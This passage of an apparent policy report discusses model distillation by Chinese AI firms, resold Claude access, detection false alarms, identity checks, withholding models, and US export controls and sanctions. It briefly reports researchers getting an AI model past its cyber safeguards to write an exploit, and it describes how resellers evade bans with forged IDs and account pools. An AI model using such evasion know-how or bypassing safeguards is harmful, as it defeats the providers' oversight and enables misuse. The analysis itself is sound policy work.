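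So the charge of double standards is a fair answer to the claim that training on a competitor's outputs is inherently theft. Western developers have done it openly, sometimes against the provider's terms, and the providers tolerated it. But these cases don't excuse the alleged frauds, because Alpaca's developers explained publicly where their data came from rather than hiding behind thousands of false accounts.

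### What the reply leaves out

Providers reply that they object to deception, not to distillation. This is partly persuasive, because a company that lies about who and where it is deprives the provider of the chance to refuse. If the company pays with stolen card details, it also harms a cardholder who has no part in the dispute.

Chinese companies use false identities because Anthropic won't sell to them under their real ones. A defender could offer this as an excuse, but it doesn't justify the deception, since a seller may generally choose its customers.

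The reply has a larger gap, because the providers' terms also forbid an honest customer, registered under its own name and paying the full price, to train a competing model. If fraud were the only complaint, that rule would be unnecessary. The rule protects the provider's investment, which is a legitimate aim, but the provider then has to defend the rule as a restriction on competition rather than as a protection against fraud. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid than let companies decide through their terms.

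If Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed their customers' requests to Claude, as alleged, those customers have their own complaint against the companies they trusted with their data, regardless of who owns Claude's answers or whether Anthropic's terms are enforceable.

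## Blocking access, withholding models and government penalties

Because lawsuits against Chinese companies are unlikely to achieve much, providers mostly protect their models by refusing service, which can mean turning away certain customers or keeping their best models off the market. The US government can add penalties, but so far it has mostly issued warnings.

### Who may open an account

Anthropic enforces its ban on customers in China by requiring a phone number, an overseas payment card and a matching billing address from each new customer, according to Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned by owners based in China or another unsupported country, wherever it operates. Until then, a Chinese company could buy access through a foreign subsidiary.

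In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Anthropic says it may require this when it detects signs of resale or of use from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran. It also says it bans accounts that fail the check.

A location check depends on where a request appears to come from. In April 2026 Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person. Some of that use is surely local, because Singapore is rich and has a large technology industry. But most of the accounts that Moonshot allegedly used to relay its customers' requests appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

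Limiting each account's usage doesn't help much either. The table divides traffic that Anthropic has reported by the number of accounts that carried it. The figure of 25,000 accounts comes from Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba, which Uren describes.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
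| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests, ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

These are averages, and accounts that Anthropic banned early would have carried less traffic. But a programmer whose coding agent needs dozens of requests for each task can easily make several hundred a day, so a limit low enough to stop Moonshot's relays would stop that programmer first. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest looking for subtler signs, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

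Anthropic therefore looks for features that accounts share and tries to trace the accounts to one organization, so that it can act against them all at once. This works better than banning accounts one at a time, but Alibaba still had a second pool of accounts ready when Anthropic banned the first. In the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, other accounts replaced the banned ones within hours, according to Just Security.

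The reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that the safeguards have some effect, though nobody has separated the effect of account controls from that of hiding reasoning traces. If other providers don't have similar controls, much of the effect of Anthropic's controls will be to send followers to those providers, as reportedly happened when Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models.

### The market for resold access

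Most customers in the resale market aren't trying to build a rival to Claude. Besides the academics, programmers and hobbyists mentioned earlier, Qian lists businesses and people who build Claude into their own apps. Demand is strong even though good Chinese models are available. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude for writing code.

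These customers often pay 1 yuan for usage that Anthropic sells for $1. At roughly 7 yuan to the dollar, that is about 14% of the official price. Chinese developers explain the discount with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning the reseller makes money from the same customer in three ways.

The first is cheap supply. Resellers collect free trial credits, buy other people's unused allowances and divide flat-rate subscriptions among several customers. If a $200 monthly subscription allows as much use as $2,000 would buy through the API, a reseller could sell that use for $300, which is 85% below the API price, and make $100. Some resellers also use accounts opened with stolen cards, which cost them almost nothing. Qian couldn't establish how common this is.

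The second is cheating the customer. Someone who pays for Anthropic's Opus may get answers from a smaller Claude model or from a Chinese model. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German research institute. On a medical test, what resellers sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37%, while the real model scored 84% through Google's API. This also affects distillers, because a company that buys through such a reseller may train on a weaker model's answers.

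The third is selling the logs. Every request and response passes through the reseller's server, so the reseller can keep a copy with no extra work. Logs from coding tools are especially valuable because they contain real problems, the model's attempts and often whether the result worked. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit came from selling logs, and she thinks the very lowest prices depend on it.

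Uren presents log sales as an established part of the business, but he relies on Qian, who wrote in May 2026 that nobody had verified whether resellers systematically collect and sell logs, or to whom. Anthropic's September allegation that SenseTime bought such logs is more specific, though Anthropic is an interested party and the allegation concerns one buyer. Qian also found several collections of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, with no clear account of where they came from.

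The market for resold access is hard to shut down because it has many kinds of customers. If every Chinese AI company stopped distilling, students and programmers would still pay for access, and resellers could still save the logs. The work is also split among different people, who supply the accounts, run the servers and find the buyers, so when a provider bans one operator, the rest can carry on with another.

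Making resold access more expensive would also deter students before the large companies it is meant to stop. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1.5 trillion tokens, the lower estimate given earlier, they would have cost $15 million at an illustrative official price of $10 per million tokens, or $1.5 million with a 90% discount. Alibaba could afford either, but few students could pay ten times as much. A large company is more likely to have trouble finding enough working accounts than paying for them.

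### False alarms

When distillers are rare, even an accurate detector mostly flags honest people, as in the earlier example about altered answers. Let $\pi$ be the share of accounts that distil, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags. Then the honest share of all flagged accounts is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f+\pi d}$$

In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million accounts were distillers, $d$ was 90% and $f$ was 0.5%, so about 85% of the flagged accounts belonged to honest customers. Lowering the false-alarm rate $f$ to 0.1% still flags 999 honest customers along with 900 distillers. At 0.01%, about 100 honest customers are flagged, making up 10% of the list.

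A provider usually has to miss more distillers to get that improvement. If the stricter detector catches only 40% of them, 600 accounts go undetected and honest customers make up 20% of the list. All these figures are invented. Anthropic's September report gives no false-alarm rate for its distillation detectors, so outsiders can't tell how the company balances false alarms against missed distillers.

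An identity check can help because it gives flagged customers a way to keep their accounts. The first detector flags 900 distillers and about 5,000 honest customers. Suppose 95% of the honest customers complete the check and 90% of the distillers fail it. The provider then bans 810 distillers and about 250 honest customers. The other 4,750 honest customers keep their accounts, but they have to hand over a photo ID because the detector wrongly flagged them.

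The benefit depends on how hard the check is to cheat. Qian reports that suppliers to the resale market use forged identities or recruit real people in poorer countries to complete checks. If only 30% of the distillers failed the check, the provider would ban 270 of them along with 250 honest people. Criminals may also later use the recruits' identities for fraud.

Linked accounts provide stronger evidence than a single account. Suspicious requests from one account may be a coincidence, but the same requests from 50 accounts that share a payment method probably aren't. However, a mistake about linked accounts affects everyone in the group. Ordinary customers can share a payment method or a network address because they work in the same university department, and a provider that misreads the connection could cut off the whole department.

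Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks show a milder way to handle uncertainty. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's detectors to block many requests that were probably harmless. When they block one, Anthropic tells the customer and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A provider could similarly give suspected distillers a weaker service, and tell them so, until they confirmed who they were. This would spare honest customers both a ban and the secretly altered outputs discussed earlier. It wouldn't stop followers from distilling the older model, which they have been happy to use.

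### Sharing warnings among rivals

Followers spread their requests over several providers, and each provider sees only the requests it receives. According to Anthropic, Zhipu sent security problems to another American company's top model and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic's records of the grading would be easier to interpret alongside the other company's records of the questions.

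The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise model providers, cloud companies and the services that route requests among models to compare what they see. The advice is voluntary, but Anthropic says it already does some of this.

Antitrust law makes companies cautious about sharing information with one another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete, and regulators are suspicious when competitors exchange information about customers or agree on whom to refuse. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that uncertainty over the rules was limiting what the companies shared. The article argues that courts would probably allow them to share narrow security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network, but that company lawyers will hesitate without clearer guidance.

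In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent by saying that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress added legal protection the following year. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation.

Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. A customer whom Anthropic wrongly identifies as a distiller can still use GPT or Gemini, but loses every leading American model if OpenAI and Google act on Anthropic's warning without checking it. Companies could reduce this risk by treating a rival's warning as a reason to investigate, but nobody has published rules for appeals or for removing a name.

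### Keeping the best model private

Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected partners. This is the clearest success any provider has reported, but it is unsurprising, because a company needs access to a model to collect millions of its responses.

Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly because it can find and exploit software flaws. The public can use Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Withholding Mythos therefore protects the abilities that Fable's safeguards block, but Anthropic still sells access to much of the model's general skill at reasoning and programming.

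Withholding a model from everyone would protect more but also cost more. In an earlier example, each extra month of a company's lead was worth $200 million. If API sales brought in $100 million of profit a month, keeping the model out of the API for five months would cost $500 million, so the company would need to gain at least two and a half months of lead to break even. Lambert and Brand estimate that distillation gains followers "a few months" in particular areas, so withholding the model might or might not gain the company that much. A company that earned little from its API would find the choice easier.

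Lambert has raised the less drastic option of offering the best models only inside a company's own products. The company's coding assistant, for example, could use the newest model while outside developers got an older one. The provider would see the whole task, control the instructions given to the model and more easily notice a customer generating millions of outputs.

But many of the subscriptions that resellers divide up are already for such products. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, and that MiniMax distilled reasoning and programming skills from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Moving models into products would probably reduce automated collection, but logs of real work, which are some of the best training data, would still be available. It would also harm businesses that build on the API,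 including those that compete with the provider's own products.

Providers could also keep their largest model private and sell a smaller one trained on its outputs. Customers would get part of the improvement, and followers could train only on the smaller, weaker model's outputs. Providers already make cheaper models this way, so the cost would be the revenue lost by not selling the larger one.

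Withholding a model also hurts people who have good uses for it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group that uses it to defend software, so other defenders had to work without it. Outside researchers can't test a withheld model's safety either. These losses may be acceptable when a model is dangerous, but they are harder to justify when the main purpose is to slow a competitor.

### What the US government has done

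The table lists the main American measures and proposals of 2026. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards.

| Date | Measure | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | White House memo NSTM-4 | Federal departments | In effect |
| April | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | The executive branch, and anyone who deals with a company it sanctions | Approved in committee |
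| June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Lifted after 18 days |
| June | Adding DeepSeek and others to the Entity List | Their suppliers | Not carried out |
| July | Talks with Chinese regulators in Chengdu | Nobody | No concrete commitments |
| September | Advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI | Nobody | Published |
| October | AI Cyber Defense Act | NIST | Proposed |
| November | Licences for overseas computing | Those who supply computing from advanced US chips | In effect |

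The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4 on 23 April. The memorandum is addressed to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The administration promises to tell AI companies what it knows about distillation campaigns, to help them coordinate, and to work with them on good defensive practices. It also promises to "explore" ways of holding foreign companies accountable.

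The memo penalized nobody and had no visible effect on the companies it was about. Alibaba's alleged campaign began the day before the memo and grew much larger over the following months. Uren mocked the commitment to explore measures rather than take them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from a Washington research institute, calls for specific ways to hold companies accountable and a policy that links distillation to access to advanced chips.

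The September advisory seems to follow from the memo's promise to share information. It gave companies practical advice and a list of accused companies, but again set no penalties. In June, President Trump had also told the military and intelligence agencies to help protect frontier models from distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

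### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. This was the strictest American measure so far, though it wasn't about distillation. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, because American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it turned off both models for everyone.

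Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters a broader worry in Washington that Chinese or Russian military intelligence services might misuse advanced models. None of these accounts gives distillation as the reason for the directive.

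Anthropic trained a new detector that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented distillation of these models, but only because they kept everyone else from using the models too. The controls would have done little about the campaigns Anthropic has described, because those targeted its Opus models, which stayed available. Zhipu allegedly kept distilling the Opus models that June. To stop followers this way, the government would have to restrict every model still worth copying, not just the newest.

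The government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to the German broadcaster DW. A gradual release lets some customers use the new model, but it has the same weakness if followers can learn enough from the previous one.

### Sanctions that exist on paper

Many who want penalties would start with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company any goods, software or technology covered by American export rules, and the department normally refuses to grant one. Wildeford and Bearman think the published evidence already meets the legal test for listing a company, which is reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests.

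In mid-June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the list. Uren says the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The threat of a listing therefore had little chance to change anyone's behaviour.

Putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List may not stop it from training on a frontier model's outputs. The department listed SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, for reasons unrelated to distillation, and if Anthropic's accusations are right, both later used Claude's outputs. A listing makes chips harder to get, which may even make outputs more attractive. The threat of a listing might deter a company that could stay off the list by stopping, but the government would have to explain those terms and keep to them.

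Wildeford and Bearman also propose using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires the president to identify foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, serious thefts of American trade secrets. Penalties can include frozen assets and travel bans, and can also apply to people who provide important support for a theft, which could include resellers. The government first used the act in February 2026. To use it here, officials would have to argue that collecting a model's answers is theft of a trade secret, which Wildeford and Bearman admit would be a new interpretation.

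Such penalties would affect Americans too. Just Security points out that cloud companies and services that route requests among models would have to screen their customers more carefully. Full financial sanctions could also raise difficult questions for American companies whose products use Chinese open-weight models. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American startups have asked the government not to cut off those models.

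### Bills in Congress

H.R. 8283 would give the government 180 days to identify the companies that extract abilities from American models and the people who provide fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of offenders, report to Congress a month later and update the report annually for three years. A government committee would then vote on whether to add each offender to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze offenders' property.

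Just Security considers that discretion useful because the president could offer to withhold penalties if a company stopped distilling. It also values the requirement to investigate how much each company relies on distillation, since the public evidence doesn't establish this. But the administration already has discretion over the Entity List and decided in June not to use it. A public list might make it more embarrassing for the administration to do nothing, but it might not make penalties much more likely.

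The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031. In June, Huizenga offered it as an amendment to what appears to be the annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

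Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, report that by mid-October the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate's armed services committee had passed its own version. Offering an amendment to either bill doesn't guarantee its inclusion. On 15 November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, an article in a Brown University student journal, was still urging the government to pass the distillation bill. If the bill isn't law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

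A newer House proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST write voluntary standards for protecting models from distillation by organizations connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It contains no sanctions. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from the ordinary sharing of models. That definition could be the most useful part of the bill, because companies and agencies currently differ on what counts as an attack.

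One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Pat Harrigan, told Johnson that followers can stay six to 12 months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the spending. That would cut spending by a factor of 10 to 20, well above Epoch AI's tentative guess for the savings in compute alone. Harrigan may have been counting other savings, such as research that followers don't have to do, but he gave no source for the figure.

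### Talks with Beijing

American officials have also tried diplomacy. The day after NSTM-4, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. Support from other governments would help, because many resellers and data centres are in countries where the United States can't act alone.

The July talks in Chengdu produced no concrete commitments, and AsiaOne's account of the Chinese position comes from an American official. The same month, a senior White House official publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026).

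The Chinese government might more readily agree to a narrower request, to enforce its own rules against resellers. Qian says these rules forbid anyone to offer AI services without registration and a security assessment, and that most resellers ignore them. The government could close many resellers without accepting the American view of distillation, but she doubts that it wants to, because Chinese developers benefit from the access resellers provide. The only publicly known Chinese investigation concerns whether DeepSeek and Moonshot exposed users' data to Anthropic.

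China's Ministry of Commerce hasn't said how it would carry out its September threat to retaliate. Before the ministry made that threat, the administration had decided not to list DeepSeek, which suggests that the risk of a wider trade dispute was already limiting what it would do.

### Restricting overseas computing

On 19 November, the Commerce Department began limiting Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing from advanced American chips in other countries by requiring licences. Previously, a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. The requirement affects the businesses that supply this computing, which have something to lose by ignoring American law.

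This rule doesn't stop a company from collecting outputs, but losing rented chips makes those outputs less useful, because a follower still needs its own computing for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Unlike a ban on accounts, the rule also applies to companies that never distil. Someone might therefore support it even if they think distillation is harmless, or not support it if they object only to fraudulent accounts.

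There are some early signs of an effect besides the delays forecast at Moonshot and Z.ai. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. A loss of Chinese customers would push rental prices down, but they change for many reasons, so this is weak evidence.

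The data centres' search for new customers suggests that suppliers expect the government to enforce the rule, but it doesn't show how much computing Chinese companies have lost. Those companies could obtain licences, rent chips through intermediaries or use more Chinese chips. An intermediary would have to hide thousands of chips running in one place for months, which is harder than hiding a few thousand accounts that each send a handful of requests a day.
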